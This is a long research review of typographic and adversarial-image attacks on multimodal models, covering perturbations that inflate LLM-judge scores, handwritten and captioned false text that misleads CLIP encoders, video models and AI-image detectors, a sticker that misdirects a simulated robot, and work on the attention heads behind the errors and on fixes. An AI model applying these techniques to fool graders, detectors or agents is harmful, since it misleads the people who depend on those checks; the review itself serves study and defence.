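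Some organisations use multimodal models to grade images, for example on how well a generated picture matches its description. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tried to raise those grades with perturbations of at most 8/255. One of the grading methods is particularly relevant here because its score is based on a token probability. The judge is asked "Does this figure show …?", followed by the description, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes", multiplied by 100.

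The attack breaks the description into small yes-or-no questions and raises the probability of "Yes" to each. It also moves the model's internal state towards the average state for images that score highly. With full access to LLaVA-1.5, the attack raised the average score on 750 generated pictures from 63.0 to 98.6. Random noise left it almost unchanged, at 62.5. So an image can raise a model's token probability for a chosen answer to nearly 1. The VMA experiments did not measure this probability.

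Part of the effect carried over to larger models in the same family. Images computed on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter version from 67.4 to 80.8, and images computed on a small Qwen2.5-VL raised the score of a larger one from 79.2 to 90.6.

The effect almost disappeared on GPT-5. The researchers could not read its token probabilities, so they used three methods in which the judge writes a grade out of 100. The average grades rose by 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points. The paper says the images successfully deceived the commercial models, but random noise alone moved some of the larger Qwen model's grades by up to 0.78 points, so these figures are not good evidence that the attack worked on GPT-5.

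Several differences between the experiments may explain why this result differs from the high transfer rates elsewhere. Wang and colleagues computed their images on one complete multimodal model, using its answers and internal state, while the successful transfer attacks match the embeddings of several encoders. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar pattern, in which images meant to control a model's behaviour transferred unreliably but images meant to cause misrecognition transferred well. GPT-5 also gave the unaltered pictures grades of about 79 to 84, which left less room for improvement than in a test that replaces one object with another.

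### Misreading or lost doubt

The commercial models in these experiments mostly gave their false answers in a confident tone. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are faithfully reporting a misreading. If so, a model that processes Roaccutane as Natalben should be about as confident as it would be if shown a real packet of Natalben. The attack would then work by replacing a question that calls for a warning with one that allows reassurance, without suppressing any doubt.

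Five models called the drug safe in every attempt. When Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a generated picture of a woman next to a version altered to match a man, it described two people of different genders. Grok and ChatGPT also denied that the two pictures showed the same person. Extra reasoning did not reliably correct the error, as one would expect if little in the model's representation of the image contradicted the false answer.

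But the substitution is not complete. When Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the two pictures had been manipulated, all the models picked the right one and cited visible noise. The noise gave them a reason for doubt, but they used it only when asked. The question about the article's text worked in the same way.

The models' answers about the historical photographs also show signs of uncertainty that a user who asked only once would not see. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once in five attempts. Claude did so only 15 times in total. It can have called the event fake on all five attempts for at most two of those seven photographs, because three would have brought its total to at least 19. Claude therefore gave different verdicts on the same image across attempts for at least five photographs.

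None of these studies measured the commercial models' confidence before and after the alteration. The prompts also discouraged hedging, for example by limiting answers to 25 words or asking for the bottom line. A before-and-after comparison should also include a genuine picture of the target and repeat each question several times. If the model is equally confident about the altered image and the genuine target, it has misread the picture. If its answers are less consistent on the altered image but sound just as sure, the wording doesn't reflect uncertainty that repeated questioning could reveal.

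This distinction affects whether an office can catch the error by asking the agent five times and comparing the answers. That check might have exposed many of Claude's mistakes about the photographs, but it would not have exposed the error about the drug, which five models approved five times out of five.

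## Experiments with readable false text in the image

Prominent text was the main obstacle to the attacks on commercial models. A typographic attack instead exploits the models' reliance on text by adding false words that anyone looking at the image can read.

### A handwritten word beside an object

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. Nine people took the pictures on different phones, in homes, shops and streets. The researchers then made two edited versions of each photograph. In the clean version, they covered the word with the note's colour. In the synthetic version, they digitally put the same word back in a standard font.

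They tested 99 vision encoders without a language model. An encoder was right if its embedding of the photograph was closer to the object's name than to the word handwritten in the photograph. The handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between encoders. One CLIP encoder from OpenAI fell from 99% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its embedding was closer to the handwritten word in about two thirds of the photographs. Some weaker encoders, which got 90% or less of the photographs without handwriting right, lost no accuracy, possibly because they never learned to read well enough to be misled.

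Larger notes caused more errors. Training data mattered more than encoder size. Large encoders were no more resistant than small ones, but encoders with the same design and different training data scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten words.

The digital words lowered the encoders' accuracy by 36 points, ten more than the handwritten ones did. For complete multimodal models, the two versions of the attack produced the same outcome on about 81% of images. Researchers can therefore use digital text as a reasonable substitute for handwriting, although it may exaggerate the effect on encoders.

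### The same encoder with different language models

All the LLaVA models in the study use the OpenAI encoder that fell to 34%. The researchers showed each model a photograph and asked whether it depicted the object or the written word.

| Model | Clean twin | With the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
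| LLaVA, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |

The largest model chose correctly for most of the photographs that the encoder alone misclassified. The language model must therefore have received enough information about the object, even though the encoder's overall embedding was closer to the wrong word.

Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement from the 13- to the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the larger language model. However, the two versions also use language models from different families, Vicuna and Yi, so size may not be the only cause. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions differ by 19 points despite being almost the same size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one (52% against 58%), and only the 27-billion one did much better (82%).

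Improving the encoder alone did not help. A version of LLaVA trained with an encoder that scored 75% on its own on the handwritten words scored 45%, compared with 55% for the same model with the original encoder. Its accuracy on the clean photographs also fell, from 97% to 90%, so the new encoder may have worked less well with that language model. Warning the model in the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

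The commercial models in this study date from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o fell by only 2.7 points, to 96.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 by about 8 points and GPT-4o mini by about 15. The task was unusually easy, because the object was in plain view and the note made no claim about it, so these results are weak evidence that stronger models had almost outgrown the problem. Newer models have done much worse when the picture was harder to interpret or the text was more relevant to the question.

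The models also had to answer with only "(a)" or "(b)". A model that recognized both the clock and the word "taxi" could not mention the conflict, so the experiment measures how often models chose the wrong answer, but not whether the text made them less uncertain.

### Captions that contradict a video

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to measuring doubt. Its benchmark has 6,057 samples built from three collections of videos with multiple-choice questions: LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. The questions concern the timing of events, actions, objects and positions. A model sees a video without added text, with a caption that agrees with the scene, or with one that contradicts it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false captions, people checked them, and the researchers put them on every frame.

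In one example, a person opens a refrigerator twice, but the caption says three times. In another, someone secures wooden beams, but the caption describes cutting metal.

On VideoMME, the false captions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 74.1% to 58.8%. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, fell from 42.7% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. However, the paper's main results table gives 28.4% for what appears to be the same measurement, so the size of Qwen3-VL-8B's drop is uncertain. Larger open models did better but remained vulnerable. On LLaVA-Video, accuracy with false captions was 28% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 50% for the 235-billion-parameter version.

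Each false caption expresses one of the wrong answer options, so a model could choose that option by matching its words to the caption, with little attention to the video. Open-ended questions would remove this shortcut and might produce fewer errors. None of the three conditions includes an irrelevant caption, which would show how much of the drop comes from having any text on the screen.

Each false caption has a score from 1, for a weak link to the scene, to 5, for a direct reversal of the truth. Gemini resisted false captions better as the contradiction grew stronger. But on all three collections, the open models tested without the researchers' own mitigation were misled more by captions that flatly denied what the video showed than by captions that were only slightly off.

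### Where the probability goes

Qi and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option, with no caption and with a false one. They calculated two changes for every sample:

change for the true answer = P(true answer | false caption) − P(true answer | no caption)

change for the written answer = P(written answer | false caption) − P(written answer | no caption)

They then plotted one change against the other and found three groups, which they call regimes.

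In "active misleading", the model answered correctly without the caption but chose the written answer when the caption was present. The probability of the true answer fell by as much as 1.0, and that of the written answer rose correspondingly. Qi and colleagues place the great majority of samples in this group. They do not name the model behind the plot, and the claim cannot hold for every model and collection. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered only 43% of the VideoMME questions correctly before the captions were added, so fewer than half of its samples there could belong to this group.

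In "compounded failure", the model was already wrong without the caption. Adding the caption changed the probability of the true answer little, since it was usually already low, but clearly raised the probability of the answer written in the caption. Qi and colleagues interpret this as the caption strengthening the model's commitment to a falsehood.

In cases of "facilitated correctness", the model still answered correctly and its probabilities barely changed. For some of these samples, the probability of the correct answer rose slightly. A false caption can have this effect if part of it is true. The caption about the refrigerator gives the wrong count but correctly states that someone opens a refrigerator, which could help the model answer a question about what the person is doing.

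These groups describe changes in probability, which differ from changes in doubt. The invented numbers below show four ways a false caption could change a model's probabilities.

| The model without the caption | True answer | Written answer | Another wrong answer | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 0.95 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.95 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Right but unsure | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.90 |
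| Wrong, already favouring the written answer | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.90 |
| Wrong, favouring another answer | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

The model goes from uncertain to confident only in the middle two rows. In the top row, it goes from a confident true answer to an equally confident false one. The top two rows would both count as active misleading, although a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the original answer in the first row and held it back in the second.

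In the most extreme cases, the published changes alone show how confident the model was before and after the caption was added. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an answer that lost almost 1.0 must have started near 1, and one that gained almost 1.0 must have ended near 1. The model was therefore almost certain of the true answer without the caption and almost certain of the false answer with it. A program checking the answer's probability would have accepted it both times. Smaller changes are ambiguous without the starting probability. An answer that gained 0.4 could have gone from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 0.55 to 0.95.

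The bottom two rows would both count as compounded failure, because the model was already wrong and the written answer gained probability. But the caption strengthens an existing error only if the model already favoured the written answer. Otherwise, it replaces one error with another, or shifts the model only partway towards the written answer and leaves it less confident than before. This could happen often, since each question has three wrong options. Qi and colleagues do not separate the two cases, so their results show that captions make the written falsehood more probable in models that are already wrong, but not how often captions make models more confident in the same mistake.

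Qi and colleagues also conclude that captions have their strongest effect when a model is already visually uncertain. They infer this uncertainty from the model's wrong answers on those samples, but wrong answers are not a reliable sign of uncertainty. Zhang's blurring experiments showed that multimodal models can give wrong answers with probabilities above 0.99. A more direct test would sort the samples by how evenly the model spread its probability across answers before the caption appeared, then compare the changes after it appeared. The conclusion is plausible, since weak visual evidence leaves more room for text to affect the answer, but the results from the three groups do not establish it.

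The questions had no "cannot tell" option, so the study measures any drop in uncertainty only through probabilities. We do not know whether a model that would normally abstain would instead state the falsehood written in the image.

### Training a model to compare the caption with the scene

To reduce these errors, Qi and colleagues built a system called VTHM-MoE around Qwen3-VL-8B. It processes the video with two encoders, one specialised for reading text and one for representing the scene. It then subtracts the scene's representation from the text's and passes the difference to the language model as a direct signal that the text and scene disagree.

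The system also adds four small networks, or experts, halfway through the language model, one each for errors about time, actions, objects and positions. A router sends each token to one expert. It combines its ordinary preference with a guess about the type of contradiction, and gives that guess a weight of

(1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the cosine similarity between the text and scene representations. The weight is 0 if they match exactly and 0.5 if they are unrelated. The routing therefore changes most when the caption and the scene disagree, which should leave true captions useful. The researchers trained only the added parts, on about 7,000 samples from LLaVA-Video.

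The table shows accuracy with false captions.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 29.7% | 16.2% |
| VTHM-MoE | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |

The system made large gains over the original model on all three collections, but it beat Gemini only on LLaVA-Video, the source of its training samples. On VideoMME, more than half of its answers were still wrong. Part of its success may therefore come from familiarity with the style of LLaVA-Video questions.

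Simpler methods improved accuracy less. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy on LLaVA-Video by less than two points. Combining this prompt with fine-tuning raised accuracy to 55.9%. The results reported for the combination on VideoMME are almost identical to the LLaVA-Video figures, which looks like a copying error, so we can't tell how well it worked there.

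Qi and colleagues report that VTHM-MoE also did better than the original model on videos without captions and on videos with true captions. This matters because a model could resist every false caption by ignoring text altogether. The method would be less useful for invoices because it detects conflicts between words and a scene, while a PAID stamp on an unpaid invoice conflicts with other words.

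### Text about whether a picture is real

Some people use multimodal models to judge whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated. The evidence is often subtle, unlike the clock in SCAM. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (September 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee tested how text on the picture affects the model's verdict.

The researchers added a one-word verdict such as "REAL", an instruction to give that verdict, a file path containing a folder called "real" or "fake", or a company logo. A Getty Images logo suggested that the image was a photograph, and a Gemini logo suggested that it was AI-generated. As a control, they added two random words, such as "piano basket". The table shows how often the additions reversed correct verdicts on the Ivy-Fake collection.

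| Addition | GPT-5.4, real called fake | GPT-5.4, fake called real | Claude Sonnet 5, real called fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 7% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| One-word verdict | 33% | 45% | 61% | 37% |
| Instruction | 33% | 58% | 35% | 40% |
| File path | 80% | 17% | 97% | 14% |
| Logo | 41% | 46% | 31% | 32% |

The additions reversed far more verdicts than random words did, so the meaning of the text caused most of the reversals. For some of the specialised detectors, random words accounted for more of the effect. On the same collection, they led a detector called Veritas++ to accept 25% of the fakes it had previously caught. The one-word verdict raised this only to 35%, so most of these reversals probably had little to do with what the text means.

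A model that answers "real" when the image contains an instruction to do so may only be following that instruction, as in visual prompt injection. The file path and the logo contain no instructions, so they are better tests of whether a model treats the text as evidence.

These percentages cover only the pictures that a model first judged correctly. Without any added text, GPT-5.4 recognised just 49% of the fakes. The instruction then reversed 58% of those correct verdicts. Assuming GPT-5.4 still misjudged the fakes it had missed before, it would have accepted about 79% of all the fakes as real, up from 51%.

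Models that could answer either directly or after reasoning were easier to mislead when they reasoned in 42 of 48 comparisons. With Qwen3.8, for example, the one-word verdict made the model call 42% of the real pictures it otherwise judged correctly fake when it answered directly, and 87% when it reasoned first. Random words also had a larger effect with reasoning (25% against 16%), so a general tendency to suspect pictures explains some of the increase, but not most of it. In examples of the reasoning, models cite the added text as evidence for their verdict.

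Larger models were not safer when Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 200 pictures. The two larger models judged unaltered pictures more accurately than the smallest, but one of them was the easiest to mislead in seven of the ten combinations of addition and direction. This differs from the LLaVA results, perhaps because the text relates differently to the question. A more capable model may be better at ignoring a note saying "taxi", which is irrelevant to identifying a clock, but also better at using a file path or logo, which could be real evidence of where a picture came from.

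### True text can correct errors

Lee and colleagues also reversed the experiment by adding true text to pictures that two specialised detectors had misjudged. If models follow the meaning of the text, true text should correct some of their errors.

| Addition | Ivy-xDetector, fakes corrected | Ivy-xDetector, real pictures corrected | Veritas++, fakes corrected | Veritas++, real pictures corrected |
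|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 2% | 74% | 10% | 6 of 9 |
| One-word verdict | 44% | 84% | 59% | 7 of 9 |
| Instruction | 48% | 100% | 55% | 9 of 9 |
| File path | 28% | 94% | 58% | 6 of 9 |
| Logo | 2% | 96% | 11% | 8 of 9 |

The evidence is strongest for fakes that the detectors had taken for real. The true one-word verdict corrected about half of these errors, while random words, used as a control, corrected few. When Ivy-xDetector had misjudged real pictures, the true verdict corrected 84% of the errors and random words corrected 74%, so most of the effect came from having text on the picture. Veritas++ had misjudged only nine real pictures, too few to support a separate conclusion.

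The detectors can therefore follow true text as well as false text. This limits their use for checking where a picture came from, because the verdict may repeat what someone wrote on the picture. The experiments counted a response without a valid verdict as a failed attack. They recorded verdicts but no confidence scores, so they show how often text changed the models' conclusions but not whether it made the models more confident.

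### A label that a robot acts on

False text can also affect what a machine does. In *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026), Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and take it to a particular place. They put a sticker bearing the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The robot picked the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (68%).

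The original robot used a recognition system that written words do not mislead. Iranmanesh and Liu added a CLIP encoder to make the final choice of target object, as some other robots do. They also confirmed the weakness in EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent, but the 68% applies only to their modified robot. The unmodified robot reached the final placement in only 59 of the 1,199 simulated trials. The researchers used only those 59 so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker.

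The robot accepted an object as its target if the similarity between the picture of the object and the target's name was above 0.28. Without stickers, other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the true target between 0.28 and 0.30. But the word "cup" on a sticker can score in the same range as a real cup, because CLIP gives the written word and the object similar embeddings.

The robot's software therefore misidentifies the sticker as a target with high confidence. Raising the threshold would not help. At 0.30, the robot would miss nearly all real targets, and any lower threshold that admits real targets would also admit stickers. This is because the score measures how well an image matches a word, and a written copy of the word matches it very well.

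The robot also stored its conclusions in a three-dimensional map of the room. In several trials, it mistook the sticker for its target, went on exploring and later returned to pick it up, relying on the map instead of looking again. An office agent's conversation history can preserve an error in a similar way.

The physical consequences were less dramatic than the title suggests. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. A real gripper might fail to lift a flat sticker, but the simulation does not model contact and lets the robot pick up anything close enough. In the other three attacks, the robot took a knife standing in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the label was visible in the background of the knife's picture. These three cases show how a label can lead a robot to a dangerous object that nobody had labelled.

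### When written text deserves trust

Labels are usually true, and a model that ignored them would be poor at reading medicine packets and useless for invoices. Qi and colleagues note that the text in existing video benchmarks mostly agrees with the scene, so relying on captions is reasonable for a model trained on similar material. In their false-caption condition, relying on captions always leads to the wrong answer, but the model gets no advance indication of this.

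How far text should change a model's mind depends on how often people would write it if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the relation in terms of odds, the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before × P(text | true) ÷ P(text | false)

Suppose an invoice shows a balance due but also has a PAID stamp. Without the stamp, the office's AI agent would give the invoice a 10% chance of having been paid. In an honest office, clerks might stamp half of the paid invoices and, by mistake, 0.5% of the unpaid ones. The stamp is then 100 times as likely on a paid invoice, which raises the chance of payment to about 92%. If someone has been forging stamps on 10% of the unpaid invoices, the stamp is only about five times as likely on a paid one, and the chance rises to about 36%. An agent that accepts only answers it considers more than 90% likely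 should report "paid" in the first office and ask someone in the second, although the two invoices look identical.

Whether a model should rely on written text also depends on how strong the other evidence is. In SCAM, the clean photographs left almost no doubt about the object, and the sticky note made no claim about it, so choosing "taxi" for a clock was plainly a mistake. The video questions were harder. Qwen3-VL-8B answered fewer than half of the VideoMME questions correctly without captions, so relying on a caption was often more reasonable than relying on its own reading of the scene. Switching from near certainty in the true answer to near certainty in the written one is harder to defend.

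A writer's motives also affect how credible a claim is. Someone passing off a fake has good reason to write "real" on it, but people rarely have a reason to mark their own photographs as AI-generated. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 seem to make a similar distinction with file paths, since a path suggesting a fake reversed many more verdicts than one suggesting a real photograph. In the examples that Lee and colleagues give, models treat the first kind of path as evidence and the second as misleading. This is usually sensible, but it helps anyone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph. With the right file path on the picture, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 97% of the real photographs it had previously accepted.

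An invoice is a harder case than any of these experiments because both conflicting claims are written. If the printed status reads "unpaid" and the stamp reads PAID, an innocent explanation is that someone paid the bill after the supplier printed it. Reading the image more accurately would not help the agent choose between the two. It would need to know who applied the stamp and when, which it could learn from the bank ledger but probably not from the image.

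## Studies of model internals: why written words override what is pictured

To find out why a written word can outweigh the object beside it, researchers have looked inside CLIP encoders.

### Shared units for things and their names

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied individual units in an early version of CLIP. A unit is a single number inside the network, and one way to study it is to find the images that make it largest. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that activating this unit could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. In another example, reproduced by the news site The Decoder, CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

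A unit that responds to both a thing and its name cannot by itself show which of them is in the picture, though other units might. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested whether CLIP's responses to things and to their written names could be separated. They first used only CLIP's image encoder to match photographs of places with pictures of printed words. It matched 15.6% of the photographs to the right word, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance. The encoder therefore gives a playground and a picture of the word "playground" related embeddings. But CLIP could also match pictures of nonsense strings to their spelling, which suggests that it processes letters partly independently of meaning.

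The researchers then trained a projection that reduces CLIP's 512-number embeddings to 256 numbers. The training kept each picture's embedding close to what the picture showed and pushed it away from the words written on it. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%.

The projection nearly eliminated the model's ability to read, as intended. Accuracy at matching a picture of a word to its spelling fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs without added words also fell, from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the projection removed some other visual information too.

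### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. Iranmanesh and Liu explain that training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and lowers it between the image and the other captions in the same batch. If a book cover's caption contains the title, CLIP can match the cover to its caption by reading the title, whatever the illustration shows.

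Captions that repeat text from the image are common. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words were also written in the image, or 30% if near matches count.

The researchers also painted over the text in a sample of images and measured how well each image still matched its caption. Average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas chosen without regard to the text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words.

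The way people built the collection probably strengthened the effect. They used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly, which favoured images with the caption's words printed on them. The next generation of encoders then learned from the remaining images.

Training new encoders gives more direct evidence of the cause. Lin and colleagues trained one on about 100 million images in which their software had found no text. It gave a picture of a word and the word itself an average similarity of 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It was also less accurate on ordinary photographs (53% against 63%), but it had learned from only a quarter as many images. When each training set had 12 million images, an encoder trained on images without text was more accurate than one trained on a random selection (37% against 31%).

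### How one word can change the nearest label

A toy example shows how a word can win without hiding the object. Suppose that an embedding has only three numbers, which represent how apple-like the image is, how iPod-like it is, and everything else, such as the table and the lighting. The label "apple" is (1, 0, 0) and "iPod" is (0, 1, 0). A photograph of an apple is (3, 0, 9). Because the device and its written name share a direction, a note saying "iPod" raises the second number to some value w:

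similarity to "apple" = 3 ÷ √(3² + w² + 9²)

similarity to "iPod" = w ÷ √(3² + w² + 9²)

CLIP turns similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, and applying the softmax formula. With only two labels, "iPod" and "apple", the probability of "iPod" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100 × d)), where d is the similarity for "iPod" minus the similarity for "apple".

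| Strength of the written word (w) | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.206 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 50% |
| 3.2 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.389 | 99.99% |

The evidence for the apple stays at 3 throughout, and its similarity score hardly changes. But the probability depends only on the gap between the two labels' scores, so the classifier can assign near certainty to one label even when the evidence for both is strong. It splits the probability about evenly only when the scores are almost tied.

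The error arises partly because the classifier has no label for what the picture shows. If a third label, "apple with a note saying iPod", combined the other two equally, its similarity at w = 4 would be 0.48, and the classifier would choose it.

### Finding the components that carry words

Modern CLIP encoders process an image in layers, each with several attention heads. A head determines how much information to take from each patch of the image and where to send it. One destination is a summary token, whose final state becomes the embedding of the whole image.

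In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the written word from the summary token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. The written word was hard to recover in the early layers but became much easier to recover in the second half of the network, just after a few attention heads that focused on patches containing text. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

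These heads could encode the word's meaning or only the look of its letters. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, compared synonyms, which look different, with words that look alike but differ in meaning. They found that the two kinds of information compete in the early layers.

In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published a faster way to find the heads. They add words to ordinary photographs, so they know which patches contain text. For a given feature, they then calculate how much a head's output would change if it paid slightly more attention to a patch:

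effect of the patch = A × (V − F)

A is the share of attention the patch already gets, V is how strongly the patch carries the feature, and F is the head's current output for that feature. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a patch with the word "goose", where V is 4, and a patch showing a cat, where V is 0. Its output F is the average, 2. The effect is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 for the word and 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1 for the cat. The method ignores negative effects, so this head gets the highest possible text score, 1.

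Nobody knows in advance how a head encodes each feature, so the researchers try many random directions and average the scores. They flag heads that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer. The search covers the last fifth of the layers and takes less than a minute with 1,280 images.

Silencing a flagged head means stopping it from passing information from the patches to the summary token. The table shows the effect on ViT-H, a large encoder, with 1,000 pictures of objects with misleading words on them. The last column gives results for a separate set of ordinary photographs.

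| Heads silenced | Named the object | Named the written word | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

There is good evidence that the heads help cause the errors. Silencing a handful of them makes the written word much less influential and barely affects ordinary recognition. When Hufe and colleagues raised or lowered the influence of the heads they studied, the attack became stronger or weaker to match. Liu and colleagues' method improved accuracy under attack by 8 to 36 percentage points across five encoders and four sets of images.

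Altering the encoders is less satisfactory as a repair. Hufe and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy at recognising printed words by 8 to 30 points, and Liu and colleagues did not measure its effect on reading. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered encoders only for tasks that do not require reading, such as detecting melanoma. In a CLIP-based model for that task, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads raised it back to 81.4%.

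*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) proposes keeping the encoder's ability to represent both text and pictures, and telling it in words which to represent. This could work for a photograph with a sticker on it, but it would not settle a conflict between two pieces of text on an invoice.

### Why the repair does less for complete models

Liu and colleagues also silenced heads in the vision encoders of seven complete multimodal models. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built in *Read or Ignore?* to check whether models use text when a question calls for it and ignore it otherwise. Some of its questions are about objects, and others are about writing in the same photograph. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about objects, with one of the wrong options written on the picture.

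Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points, though the abstract describes the gains as substantial. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 improved the most, from 44.4% to 46.1%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than a point.

One likely reason is that the language model receives the embeddings of all the image patches. Blocking the route to the summary token in CLIP keeps much of the written word out of the final embedding, but in a complete model the word can still reach the language model through the patches that contain it.

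How the language model handles text also matters. Waseda and colleagues retrained different parts of two models on a mix of questions that required reading the text and questions that required ignoring it. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about objects and open-ended questions about text.

| Model and part retrained | Objects, false word added | Text, no false word |
|---|---|---|
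| LLaVA-1.5, none | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, vision encoder | 83.8% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, language model | 97.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, none | 65.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, vision encoder | 62.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, language model | 98.5% | 83.2% |

Retraining LLaVA's encoder helped somewhat but made the model worse at reading. Retraining only its language model nearly solved the problem and left reading intact, so the encoder was evidently already supplying enough information about the object, as in the sticky-note experiments of Westerhoff and colleagues. The result of retraining Qwen's encoder is harder to interpret. Most of the scores, including some not shown here, are identical to the original model's, so the training may hardly have changed the encoder.

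A model could also reach these near-perfect scores by learning to rule out the option written on the picture, because that option is always wrong in these questions. With both parts retrained, Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.2% when the most misleading words were present and 98.0% when there were none. Words that only distract the model should not improve its accuracy, but they could if it used them to eliminate an option. A model that had learned this rule would do badly on pictures with true labels.

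### Legibility and embedding distance

If written words work by moving an image's embedding towards the text's meaning, the distance between the image and text embeddings should predict how well an attack works. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, April 2026) tested this by showing four models written instructions as images. It used two separate embedding models to measure the distance between each image and its text.

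Across twelve font sizes, shorter distances correlated with higher success rates, with coefficients from −0.71 to −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But most of the change in success came between 6 and 10 pixels, where the text became legible. For Mistral Large 3, the rate rose from 15% at 6 pixels to 74% at 10, and was 75% at 28.

The distance kept shrinking after success had levelled off. The correlations can be recalculated from the published averages for sizes of 10 pixels and above. With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, they are about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, −0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Embedding distance therefore seems to predict whether a model can read the text, but it is little help in predicting how strongly legible text will affect the model.

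Heavy blur increased the distance and reduced Mistral's rate from 75% to 27%. Rotating the text by 30 degrees also increased the distance, and it halved the rate. Moderate blur increased the distance slightly more than rotation did but left the rate almost unchanged, so the distance must fail to capture something about how Mistral handles tilted text.

These experiments measured obedience to written instructions, so they may not show how readily a model believes a legible false statement such as PAID.

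### Why the model doesn't hedge

The research on CLIP explains how an image of an apple with an "iPod" note on it can get an embedding closer to "iPod" than to "apple". It does much less to explain why a multimodal model would then call the object an iPod without mentioning the apple or the note. CLIP has no way to express doubt because it only ranks the labels it is given, whereas a language model can describe a conflict, ask a question or decline to answer.

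The retraining results suggest that it often has the information to do so. The language model may settle the conflict early in its processing, leaving little trace of it by the time it writes the answer. Or the conflict may remain detectable inside the network, but training has favoured a single definite answer. The studies of heads and retraining cannot distinguish these explanations because they scored which answer the model chose, not how sure it was.

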